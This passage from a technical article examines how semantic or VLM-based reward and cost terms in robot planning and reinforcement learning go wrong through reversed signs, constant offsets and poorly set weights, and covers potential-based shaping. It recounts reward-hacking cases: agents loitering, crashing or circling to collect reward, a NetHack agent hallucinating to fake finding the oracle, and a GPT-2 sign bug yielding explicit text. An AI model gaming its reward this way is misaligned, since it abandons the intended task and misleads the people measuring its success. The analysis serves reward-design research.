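| Crossing paths | 19% | 5% |
| Narrow doorway | 38% | 10% |

These figures include runs in which the researchers stepped in to prevent a collision. The average success rate also rose from about 73% to 100%, but most of the gain came from the stop signal, where the researchers counted a run as successful if the robot reacted to the gesture. The ordinary planner relied on a laser scanner that could not recognise gestures.

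Signs also mattered in the study's questionnaire, where people who had walked past the robot rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. For some statements, such as "The robot nearly collided with me", agreement indicated bad behaviour, so the researchers reversed those ratings before averaging, which usually means replacing a rating x with 6 − x. Two of the five statements about meeting head-on needed this. Without the reversal, a perfect robot would get ratings of 5, 1, 5, 1 and 5, which average 3.4, and the worst possible robot would average 2.6, so a large difference in behaviour would look small. After the reversal, the averages are 5 and 1.

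### Why a planner gives no warning

A reinforcement learning agent with a reward term whose sign is reversed needs many episodes to learn the wrong behaviour. Its combined return may rise throughout training, but someone who also tracks task success or watches the agent has time to notice the error. A planner needs no training, so it can carry out the wrong motion as soon as it uses the faulty cost.

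*Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (Jain, Chan and colleagues, 2021) points out that replanning after each action can help a robot recover from wrong predictions. Replanning does not help with a reversed sign, because every new plan minimises the same faulty cost.

A more thorough search makes a sign error more harmful. *LLMPC* (Maher, 2025) used a language model to propose plans for moving a weight on a spring and a cost function to choose the best one. With one plan per step, the cost averaged 8.21 times that of an exact planner, and with 15 plans it averaged 1.30 times. If one term in the cost function had the wrong sign, the extra plans would instead help the system find worse behaviour.

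A term whose sign looks reversed can still improve planning. Jain and colleagues searched for cost functions that compensate for a planner's short horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. In one test, a simulated car was behind a slower one and should have changed lanes, but the benefit came after the planner's five-step horizon. The search found a cost that penalised staying in the centre of the lane, which a reader of the code could easily have taken for a mistake. Planning with it reduced the true cost of the drive by 86%.

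### A separate weight for the VLM

In VLM-Social-Nav, the VLM's recommendation supplies the whole social cost. Cai and colleagues instead propose a general formula that keeps it separate. For a planned trajectory, the cost is

C = Σ (λ_g C_goal + λ_o C_obstacle + λ_s C_social) + λ_v C_vlm + λ_l C_legibility + λ_n C_naturalness

The sum runs over the steps of the trajectory. C_social penalises socially inappropriate motion, C_vlm compares the trajectory with the behaviour the VLM recommends, and the last two terms encourage motion that people can easily interpret and that looks natural. All six weights must be zero or positive and can change over time. Because λ_v is separate, a developer can turn off the VLM's recommendation without losing the other social rules.

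These terms are easy to implement with the wrong sign. Cai and colleagues describe C_goal as a measure of progress towards the goal and C_vlm as a measure of consistency with the recommended behaviour. More of either is better, but the planner minimises C, so the code must calculate the remaining distance and the deviation from the recommendation, or negate the two measures.

When the VLM recommends no action, the formula sets the whole VLM term to 0. This doesn't affect the choice if the term is 0 for every candidate. But if a program queried the VLM separately for each candidate and one request failed, a default of 0 would make that candidate look like a perfect match. In a reward with scores from 0 to 1, the same default would make it look like the worst possible match. A safe default for missing answers therefore also depends on the sign convention.

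Cai and colleagues also enforce some rules as hard constraints instead of cost terms. The planner may consider only trajectories that avoid obstacles and stay a minimum distance from where it predicts people will be. A reversed VLM term could still make the robot behave rudely, but it could not make the planner choose a trajectory that breaks those limits. How well the limits protect people depends on how accurate the predictions are. The limits matter because VLMs take between a few hundred milliseconds and several seconds to respond, while the controller commonly updates ten or more times a second. At ten updates a second, a wrong recommendation that stays in use for three seconds affects about 30 updates.

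### Costmaps with positive and negative scores

Liao, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *G2-Nav*, use a VLM to build a costmap, a map of the robot's surroundings with a cost for each position. The robot plans a path through the low-cost areas. The map combines four terms:

C = λ₁ C_goal + λ₂ C_obs + λ₃ C_obj + C_trav

They represent the distance to the goal, obstacles detected by a laser scanner, people and objects that need a social response, and ground on which the robot should not travel. The VLM gives each relevant person or object a score s:

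| Score | Meaning | Effect on the costmap |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Follow this person | Lowers the cost nearby |
| 0 | Ignore | None |
| 1 to 5 | Avoid, with 5 for safety-critical | Raises the cost nearby |

Each score multiplies a smooth bump centred on the person or object, and C_obj is the sum of these scaled bumps. Where the bump's height is 0.5, a person the robot should follow, with a score of −1, contributes a cost of −0.5, which attracts the robot. A cyclist with a score of 5 contributes +2.5, which repels it. If a programmer treated the scores as rewards and negated them, the cyclist would contribute −2.5 and attract the robot five times as strongly as a person worth following should.

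The program extracts the scores from the VLM's text by pattern matching. If the pattern missed the minus sign, −1 would become 1, and the robot would mildly avoid the people it was meant to follow.

The scores made a large difference in tests on 83 recordings of robots that people had steered through real crowds. G2-Nav's planned paths were on average 0.55 metres from the path the person took. When Liao and colleagues gave every object the default score of 3, the distance rose to 1.12 metres. They did not test reversed scores, but they list a failure in which the VLM rates all objects the same and the robot becomes too cautious.

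G2-Nav and five other methods then each made six runs in a crowded campus corridor. G2-Nav was the only method that never needed a person to intervene, and it was the fastest, averaging 278 seconds. It spent 6.9 seconds within 0.3 metres of an obstacle, compared with 4.4 seconds for the best method on that measure.

G2-Nav has a further safety check for anything that suddenly appears in the robot's path, which adds a high cost wherever the laser scanner detects something not yet registered as an object. This check would not protect against a reversed score, because it excludes registered objects. The ordinary obstacle term would still counteract the false attraction, so the outcome would depend on the weights λ₂ and λ₃.

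### A reversed sign at OpenAI

A well-documented case of a reversed reward comes from an early experiment in training language models on people's preferences. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. In one task, GPT-2 continued a passage from a book, and the continuation was meant to be positive and happy. People chose the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices to give each text y a score r(x, y), where x is the passage it continues. Reinforcement learning then trained GPT-2 to maximise

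R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here ρ(y|x) is the probability the original model gives to the text, and π(y|x) is the probability under the new model, which is being trained. If training has made a text more likely, the logarithm is positive and the reward falls. The average of the logarithm over texts the new model writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the original. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two models are identical. The weight β sets the strength of this KL penalty.

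The penalty keeps the text coherent, on topic and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In a test with an automatic sentiment score and no penalty, GPT-2 produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

During the project, a change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. They do not print the code. Their description fits if the first reversal applied to the whole of R, penalty included, and the second restored the penalty:

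| Version | What training maximises | Expected text |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | r − β log(π/ρ) | Fluent and happy |
| Everything reversed | −r + β log(π/ρ) | Gibberish |
| Actual bug | −r − β log(π/ρ) | Fluent and as bad as possible |

The bug reversed the sign of the reward once and the sign of the penalty twice. The penalty therefore still kept GPT-2 writing natural language, but the reward was now highest for the text that people liked least. If both signs had been reversed only once, the penalty would have become a bonus for moving away from the original model. The largest bonus would have gone to text that the original model would almost never write, nearly all of which is meaningless.

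The instructions told people to treat explicit or offensive continuations as strongly negative and never to choose them, even if they were cheerful. With the sign reversed, GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

An invented example with four possible continuations and β = 0.5 shows how this happens. With the penalty in place, the best policy gives each text a probability proportional to ρ exp(r/β), or to ρ exp(−r/β) with the actual bug. The last column gives the total reward, with everything reversed, for a model that always writes that text.

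| Continuation | Original probability | r | Intended training | Actual bug | Reward if everything is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 0.4 | 1.2 | 97% | 0.02% | −0.7 |
| Gloomy sentence | 0.599 | −0.8 | 3% | 2% | 1.1 |
| Explicit sentence | 0.001 | −6 | almost 0% | 98% | 9.5 |
| Random words | 10⁻³⁰ | −1 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 35.5 |

The random words rank first when everything is reversed because they are so improbable. A probability of 10⁻³⁰ is not extreme for a real model. GPT-2 generated continuations of 24 tokens (words or parts of words), each drawn from a vocabulary of 50,257.

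Normalising the reward model's scores, an ordinary precaution, could not have caught the error. Ziegler and colleagues normalised them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which fixes the offset and scale that a preference model leaves arbitrary, but scores with the wrong sign have the same mean and variance. The KL divergence could also have looked normal, since the penalty was still working.

The team was asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, could have prevented it by letting anyone rating the texts halt the run. Ratings alone could not correct the problem, because low ratings for explicit text would teach the reward model to score it lower, which would raise the reversed reward.

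The published paper contains a smaller sign error. It defines the reward model's loss as the logarithm of the probability of the labeller's choice, without a minus sign. Minimising this loss would teach the reward model to favour the texts that people rejected. The trained models generally behaved as intended, so the missing sign is probably only a printing error.

The bug also illustrates an older concern about reward design. In the 2017 Arbital essay *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a system that maximises a complete description of human values is only one reversed sign away from a system that minimises them. The essay is about hypothetical, extremely capable AI and outcomes worse than human extinction. It suggests, among other things, that people who label examples give all the worst outcomes the same label, so that the system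 never learns which is the very worst.

In the invented example, this would mean giving the explicit sentence the same −0.8 as the gloomy one. The actual bug would then produce the explicit sentence about 0.2% of the time instead of 98%. Protection would be weaker when the sign is correct, because the model would write that sentence about once in 22,000 attempts instead of practically never. Another difficulty, raised in a reader's comment on the essay, is that people's values are largely relative, so learning what they like also reveals what they dislike. That is certainly true of a preference model, which ranks the worst texts as well as the best.

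### Prompts that describe a bad outcome

A bad outcome is sometimes much easier to describe than a good one. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024) point out in *LORD* that there are countless ways to drive safely, so "drive safely" matches no particular picture, whereas a collision is easy to imagine. Their method, opposite reward design, therefore subtracts the similarity to a collision sentence from 1, as in the LORD baseline that Huang and colleagues tested.

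If a frame of normal driving has a similarity of 0.18 and a crash has 0.27, the rewards are 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 and 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. Without the minus sign, the crash would receive the higher reward.

Ye and colleagues trained agents in a simple motorway simulator with rewards based on an image, a video of the latest 30 frames, or text from a program that estimated the time to a collision and wrote sentences such as "A collision will be happening in 3 seconds". For comparison, they trained agents on the similarity to a sentence about driving safely, and one agent on a constant reward for every step it survived. An agent succeeded if it drove for more than 30 steps without a collision.

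| Reward | Training traffic | Denser traffic | Densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 88% | 53% |
| Image, collision subtracted | 100% | 88% | 65% |
| Image, safe driving | 71% | 47% | 29% |
| Video, collision subtracted | 100% | 88% | 82% |
| Video, safe driving | 100% | 76% | 59% |
| Text, collision subtracted | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Text, safe driving | 100% | 76% | 24% |

Subtracting the collision score did at least as well as scoring safe driving in every comparison, and usually better. But the constant reward, which used no model, also beat most of the safe-driving rewards. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the 1 in the formula, which rewards the agent for every step it survives. Each percentage comes from 17 runs, so in the densest traffic the image reward beat the constant by only two runs, and the text reward beat it by one. The video reward's lead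 of five runs is better evidence that the collision score itself helped.

The comparison between the two sentences is also not quite fair, because the safe-driving reward was the similarity without the added 1. Switching methods therefore changed the sentence, the sign and the offset together. Adding the same constant to both would have isolated the effect of the sentence.

Whether subtracting a score for "bad" is equivalent to adding one for "good" depends on the kind of score. If a model gives a 10% probability that the car has crashed, the probability that it has not is 90%. Maximising 0.9 and minimising 0.1 lead to the same choice. Cosine similarities have no such relationship, because an image can be unlike both sentences. These numbers are invented:

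| Frame | Similarity to "the car is driving safely" | Similarity to "the car has crashed" |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in lane | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| After a crash | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Camera covered | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Ranking frames by their "good" score puts driving in lane first. Ranking them by the negative of their "bad" score puts the covered-camera frame first, because it looks least like a crash. Both methods rank driving in lane above a crash, so a test with only those two frames would not reveal the difference.

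Even an accurate score for "crashed" describes only what to avoid. A car that is parked or driving slowly in the wrong direction has not crashed. In the training traffic, the agent with the image reward travelled 694 metres on average, compared with 930 for an agent whose reward included a bonus for speed. When Ye and colleagues added that bonus to the text reward, the distance rose from 682 to 926 metres, while the success rate fell from 100% to 94%, a difference of one run in 17. *VLM-RL* instead pairs its collision sentence with a positive one that describes what to aim for.

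Ye and colleagues suggest adding sentences for other faults, such as running a red light. Each would need its own minus sign in the reward. Negating the sentence instead, as in "the car has not crashed", is unreliable because some models score a negated instruction as highly as the original.

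## How an added term changes the best policy

A semantic term with the correct sign can still change which policy is best. The optimiser ranks policies only by their combined return, G + λF, so the term is harmless if the best policy for the task reward still has the highest combined return.

### Changes that are harmless

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number does not change which policy is best. If two policies have returns of 0.6 and 0.5, multiplying every reward by 10 makes the returns 6 and 5, so the first policy still has the higher return. The number has to multiply both terms, because multiplying only the semantic term is the same as changing its weight, λ.

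Adding a constant c to the reward at every step is harmless only under certain conditions. It raises the return of an episode with T steps by

c × (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

and the return of an episode that never ends by c / (1 − γ). If no episode ever ends, or if all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount and their order stays the same. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, state the condition more exactly: from any given state, all possible continuations must have the same length. Tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal usually break this condition. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid world gets −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, so it hurries. If a constant of 2 turns each −1 into +1, every optimal policy avoids the goal.

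Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. Any other addition may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the environment, for example, that all its episodes are the same length.

### Loiter or crash

Suppose an agent can reach a goal worth +1 in 50 steps, which ends the episode. It can also crash at the first step, which ends the episode with no task reward, or wander forever. A VLM gives every state a score of 0.25, a typical raw similarity for CLIP. Let γ = 0.99 and λ = 1.

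One programmer pays the agent the score as it stands, +0.25 per step. Another treats 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 as the distance between the image and the description, and charges the agent for it. That agent receives the score minus 1, or −0.75 per step. With the first version, finishing the task returns

0.25 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) / 0.01 + 0.99⁴⁹ = 9.87 + 0.61 ≈ 10.5

and never finishing returns 0.25 / 0.01 = 25. The table gives the return for each behaviour, with the best in bold.

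| Behaviour | Task reward only | +0.25 per step | −0.75 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal at step 50 | **0.61** | 10.5 | −29.0 |
| Never end the episode | 0 | **25** | −75 |
| Crash at the first step | 0 | 0.25 | **−0.75** |

The first agent loiters and the second crashes, even though the two versions rank all states identically. They differ by exactly 1 in every state, so any test that only compares states gives the same result for both. The score in this example contains no information about the route, so the constant alone causes both failures.

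Outweighing the constant takes a large reward or penalty. With +0.25 per step, the reward for reaching the goal would have to exceed 24.75 for finishing to be the best policy. With −0.75 per step, the designer would have to add a penalty of more than 28 for crashing.

If every episode instead lasts exactly 100 steps, whatever the agent does, the same scores are harmless. An agent that reaches the goal at step 50 collects its +1 and stays there until the episode ends, and an agent that crashes also stays where it is until then.

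| Behaviour | Task reward only | +0.25 per step | −0.75 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal at step 50 | **0.61** | **16.46** | **−46.94** |
| Never reach the goal, or crash | 0 | 15.85 | −47.55 |

Reaching the goal now scores 0.61 higher than staying out in every column. A time limit alone doesn't have this effect if the goal still ends the episode early. In the first version, even a 55-step limit lets an agent gain more by staying out until the end than by finishing at step 50.

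Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best policy because an agent receives nothing after its episode ends. A positive reward per step makes staying in the episode better than ending it, and a negative one makes it worse. Preference models do not determine this constant, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) warns that an arbitrary choice can determine whether ending an episode is desirable. It suggests treating a finished task as one that continues forever with a reward of 0, and including those empty steps when fitting the scores so that the fit has a fixed zero point.

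Researchers who simulate movement sometimes stop an episode as soon as a robot falls. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows that this can make optimisation easier by removing some poor solutions in which the optimiser could get stuck. With negative rewards, however, it adds another poor solution, which is to fall as soon as possible to end the episode. According to the paper, earlier work had not stressed this danger enough. Many benchmarks avoid it with an "alive bonus", a fixed reward for every step the robot stays up. This suits a robot that only has to keep walking, but in a task that ends at a goal, a large enough bonus would make the agent put off reaching the goal.

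### How large a bonus is too large

The return from finishing at step N, with a bonus b at every step and a goal reward R, is

b × (1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ) + γᴺ⁻¹R

Rearranging the terms gives

b / (1 − γ) + γᴺ⁻¹ × (R − bγ / (1 − γ))

The first part, b / (1 − γ), is the return from never finishing. Finishing is therefore better only if the bracket is positive, which requires b to be below R(1 − γ) / γ, or 0.0101 in the example. If the step that reaches the goal gives no bonus, the threshold is exactly (1 − γ) × R = 0.01. When γ is close to 1, the difference hardly matters, and (1 − γ) times the goal reward is a convenient rule.

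The number of steps N does not appear in the bracket, so the threshold is the same whether the goal is 5 steps away or 500. Below the threshold, the agent should finish as early as possible, but above it, every delay raises the return.

A bonus of 0.02 per step is twice the threshold. An agent that collects it forever earns 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, compared with 1 for stepping straight into the goal. This helps to explain why an agent walked in circles when code written by a language model gave it +0.02 for each step forward. Turning earned nothing, but a loop with three steps forward for every turn still averages 0.015 per step. With one step forward per turn, the average falls to 0.01, and circling is worth about as much as stepping straight into the goal. Wang and colleagues, who reported the case, note that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes.

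The per-step penalty above which crashing immediately becomes the best policy depends on the distance to the goal. It is about 0.016 when the goal is 50 steps away and about 0.107 when the goal is 10 steps away, because the penalty adds up over fewer steps. The same penalty can therefore produce an agent that heads for nearby goals but crashes when the goal is far away.

A small enough λ brings the semantic term within these limits. In the example, λ must be below about 0.040 to stop the first agent loitering and below about 0.021 to stop the second crashing. A weight of 0.05, which Fu and colleagues used for their robot arm, would be too large for either version. The limits also depend on the discount factor. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999, perhaps to help the agent plan further ahead, lowers the threshold for loitering from about 0.01 to 0.001, so a λ that was safe before may be ten times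 too large.

### An accurate progress score

A score that tracks progress perfectly can make loitering more rewarding than finishing. Suppose a model's estimate of progress rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, and the agent receives the current estimate as its reward at every step. An agent that finishes at step 50 has a return of about 19. If it stops one step short and stays there, it collects 0.98 at every later step, and its return is about 78.

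Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, call this kind of failure a "semantic trap". Their reward model estimates a robot's progress on a task on a scale from 0 to 1. They warn that naively adding such estimates to the reward can lead an agent to pursue high scores at intermediate steps rather than finish the task. They avoid the trap with potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in the estimate.

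The mistake is to reward the controller repeatedly for being at 98%. Better training data for the reward model would not solve this, since the estimates in the example are already correct.

### Experiments with constant rewards

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested how a constant reward affects what an agent learns in imitation learning. The agent gets no task reward, only a reward for actions that look like an expert's. A network called a discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert. Two common formulas convert D into a reward: −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. Both rise as D rises, so they rank actions identically.

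In some runs, the researchers fixed D at 0.5, which made the reward a constant +0.69 or −0.69 per step. They used five grid worlds. Empty and DoorKey end only when the agent reaches the goal, apart from a time limit. The other three can also end in failure:

- GoToDoor has four doors. Opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success.
- In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open a red door and then a blue one. Opening the blue door ends the episode in either case.
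- DistShift has lava, which ends the episode on contact.

The table shows success rates over 60 test episodes for each combination, 20 from each of three training runs.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant +0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant −0.69 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned, always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
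| Learned, always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned, positive or negative | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With a constant penalty of −0.69, which contains no information about the task, the agent solved Empty every time because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalty. A researcher who tested a new score only in Empty could easily mistake success there for evidence that the score was good. In GoToDoor, the agent went to the nearest door, which is red about a quarter of the time. In RedBlueDoors, a constant penalty never led to success, presumably because going straight to the blue door stops the penalty sooner.

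When the reward was always positive, training the discriminator hardly helped, and episodes in all five environments ran until the time limit. Jena and colleagues show why even a perfect discriminator can fail. Suppose it gives a fixed reward for every expert action and 0 for any other. The agent can copy the expert until just before the last step, then alternate between a wrong action and a right one, collecting the reward every second step. This yields a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.618. With γ = 0.99, the endless loop is worth about 50 times as much as the final action.

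The last row uses log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for actions that look like the expert's and negative for others. An agent that goes round in a loop then loses reward, and a constant D of 0.5 gives a reward of 0. This formula did best, or equal best, in all five environments. The differences between the last two rows are modest given only three training runs, but the positive rewards clearly failed.

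Jena and colleagues also tried an existing method that learns a reward for the time after the episode ends. It solved the Empty task every time but succeeded in only 26% of GoToDoor episodes. They attribute the low success rate to the method treating all endings alike, so opening the wrong door could earn as much as opening the right one.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Loops of this kind are much older than language-model rewards. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

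Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent riding a bicycle earns 0.001 for every metre it gets closer to a distant goal. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 20 metres brings it 40 metres closer and then takes it 40 metres back. It earns 0.04 on the way in and loses nothing on the way out, so 25 laps earn as much as a goal reward of 1, before discounting. If it lost 0.001 for every metre it moved away, each lap would earn 0 in total. Circling was also easy to learn, because a bicycle is very stable in a circle of the right size.

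Ng and colleagues traced several such "bugs" to added rewards that were not potential-based. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes some of the best-known cases, including a football robot that, much as Murphy warned, stood beside the ball and vibrated to collect the reward for touching it.

OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* describes how an agent playing the boat-racing video game CoastRunners found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, but the agent scored highly without finishing, even though it kept catching fire. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. But the game did not directly reward progress around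 the course, so these points had no separate task reward to outweigh.

### The weight at which the choice flips

A semantic term can also change the best route without making the robot loiter. Suppose the door robot, now with γ = 0.99, can reach the door in 10 steps by pushing through a group of people, or in 20 by going around them. The task reward is still +1 at the door. When the robot arrives, a VLM rates the politeness of the whole run from 0 to 1, and the program adds λ times the rating to the reward. The robot receives this only once, so it gains nothing by delaying. The short route is rated 0.2 and the detour 0.8.

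Each route has a return G from the task reward and a discounted semantic payment F, before weighting:

| Route | G | F | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 10 steps | 0.914 | 0.183 | **0.932** | 0.950 | 1.005 |
| Detour, 20 steps | 0.826 | 0.661 | 0.892 | **0.958** | **1.157** |

The choice flips where the totals are equal:

λ = (G_short − G_detour) / (F_detour − F_short) = 0.087 / 0.478 ≈ 0.18

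The robot should push through below this value and go around above it. The numerator is the task return lost by taking the detour, and the denominator is the extra semantic reward gained.

As λ increases, the best policy keeps to one of these two routes until λ reaches 0.18, then switches completely to the other, so the robot doesn't become gradually more polite. Near 0.18 the two totals are almost equal, so training runs with different random seeds may end with different routes. λ needs to be below 0.18 if the rating was only meant to speed up learning, and above 0.18 if politeness is part of the task.

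### Why a tuned weight may not carry over

The value at which the best policy changes depends on the route lengths and the gap between the ratings, so it can shift even if the model and the robot work exactly as before. A longer route also delays the rating, so the rating is discounted more heavily.

| Setting | Steps, short and detour | Ratings, short and detour | λ at which the choice flips |
|---|---|---|---|
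| Original | 10 and 20 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.18 |
| Reworded prompt | 10 and 20 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 2.0 |
| Larger building | 40 and 80 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.99 |

A developer who tested λ = 0.5 in the original setting would see the robot go around people. With the same λ in either of the other settings, it would push through. With the reworded prompt, the model still ranks the routes correctly, but its ratings are much closer together. Changing the model can have the same effect, since models differ in the range of scores they use.

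Wang and colleagues tested how the weight on a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states transfers between the smaller and larger DoorKey worlds. The bonus is multiplied by its weight and added to the reward, as a language-model term would be, although it involves no language model.

| Weight of the bonus | DoorKey-5×5 | DoorKey-8×8 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 99.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.01 | 100.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
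| 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

On the small map, the controller solved the task every time or almost never, depending on the weight. None of the three weights helped on the larger map, including the one that worked best on the small map. The experiment can't show whether some other weight would have worked there.

Rewording a prompt can also change behaviour in ways that no simple formula predicts. In one NetHack task in *Motif* (2023), the agent had to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon, and the language model's scores were added to the game's reward for reaching it. The agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts, yet it almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a monster called a yellow mold and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near another monster without attacking until that monster appeared to be the oracle, and the program recorded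 a success.

An agent trained on the game's reward alone did not discover this trick. *Motif* calls this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can together lead to bad behaviour even if neither does so alone. When the researchers reworded the prompt without significantly changing its meaning, the agent went down into the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference on another task, maximising the game score.

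The added scores may not have changed the best policy in this case. The trick earned the game's own reward, so it was already available to an agent trained on that reward alone. The scores favoured survival and exploration, which could help an agent live long enough to find the trick. A semantic term can therefore expose a flaw in the task reward as well as outweigh that reward.

When an added reward causes bad behaviour, developers often lower its weight until the behaviour disappears. Forbes and colleagues point out that this can make the reward less useful and does not generally guarantee that the best policies stay the same. *LaGEA* (2025), which trains robot arms with feedback from a VLM, describes the same difficulty, warning that the VLM signal can overpower the task reward because it is much more frequent.

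### Why training gives no warning

These failures may not produce an error message, because the learning algorithm is working as designed. It may converge on loitering or crashing because that is the best policy for the reward it received.

A training log for the loitering agent could look like this. The stages are invented, and the returns follow from the example with +0.25 per step.

| Stage of training | Behaviour | Total return | Return from the task reward | Success |
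|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Crashes after 20 steps | 4.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Middle | Reaches the goal at step 50 | 10.5 | 0.61 | 100% |
| Late | Never ends the episode | 25 | 0 | 0% |

The total return would rise throughout, even though the agent learned the task and then abandoned it. With −0.75 per step, it could rise from −75 for an agent that wanders forever to −29 for one that reaches the goal, and then to −0.75 for one that crashes immediately. Someone who watched only the return might regard the last stage as the greatest improvement.

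## Ways to combine a semantic term with a task reward

A weight on the semantic term that is safe for a robot in one building can be too large in another. Designers can avoid part of this problem by changing the term so that an agent cannot collect it repeatedly, or can collect it only after completing the task. Each of these forms still allows some failures.

### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping rewards changes in a score instead of the score itself. A potential Φ gives every state a number, such as a VLM's estimate of progress. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the program adds

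F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task reward. Ng and colleagues proved that this leaves the best policies unchanged whatever Φ is. The proof is short. In an episode of three steps, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The states in the middle each appear twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. With N steps, γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the episode never ends and the potential is bounded, the first part shrinks to 0, and the combined return is

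G − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot change the state it starts in, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The same is true from any later state s, where every available action loses the same Φ(s).

The size of λ no longer affects which policy is best, because multiplying F by λ gives shaping with the potential λΦ. The agent that stopped one step short of the goal to collect a progress score of 0.98 would now receive 0.99 × 0.98 − 0.98 ≈ −0.01 for each step it waited.

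Ng and colleagues also call this form necessary, but only for a guarantee that covers every environment, so another kind of added reward can still be harmless in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) extends the theorem by describing all changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

### Conditions for the terms to cancel

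When an episode ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the sum, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. Suppose the door robot, with γ = 0.99, can reach the right door in 10 steps for a reward of +1 or a cupboard door in 5 steps for no reward, and reaching either one ends the episode. A VLM gives the right door a potential of 2 and the cupboard, which has a more impressive door, a potential of 4. Φ(s₀) is the same for both, so it can be left out. The return is then 0.91 + 1.81 = 2.72 for the right door and 3.80 for the cupboard.

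*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) solved this by setting the potential to 0 at the end of every episode, wherever it ends. The two returns become 0.91 and 0. The same rule explains why an agent loiters for a bonus of 0.25 per step: with γ = 0.99, that bonus is potential-based shaping with Φ = −25 everywhere, but without the reward of 25 that should arrive when the episode ends.

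The potential may change during training, as it does whenever a preference model retrains. According to Forbes and colleagues, Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the best policies stay the same if the added reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent is in each state. If a state had a potential of 0.4 when the agent arrived and retraining raises it to 0.6, the program must still subtract 0.4 when the agent leaves. Subtracting 0.6 would leave an uncancelled −0.2.

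The discount factor in F must also match the one that the learning algorithm uses to add up rewards. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, deliberately use a different one. They trained language-model agents on long tasks in two text-based simulators, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. A frozen VLM compares the agent's situation with a list of milestones and gives it a potential between 0 (no progress) and 1 (task complete). The program adds γΦ(next) − Φ(current) to each reward, but sums the rewards with a smaller discount factor, γρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. A situation k steps ahead then contributes

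γ(1 − ρ)(γρ)ᵏ⁻¹ × its potential

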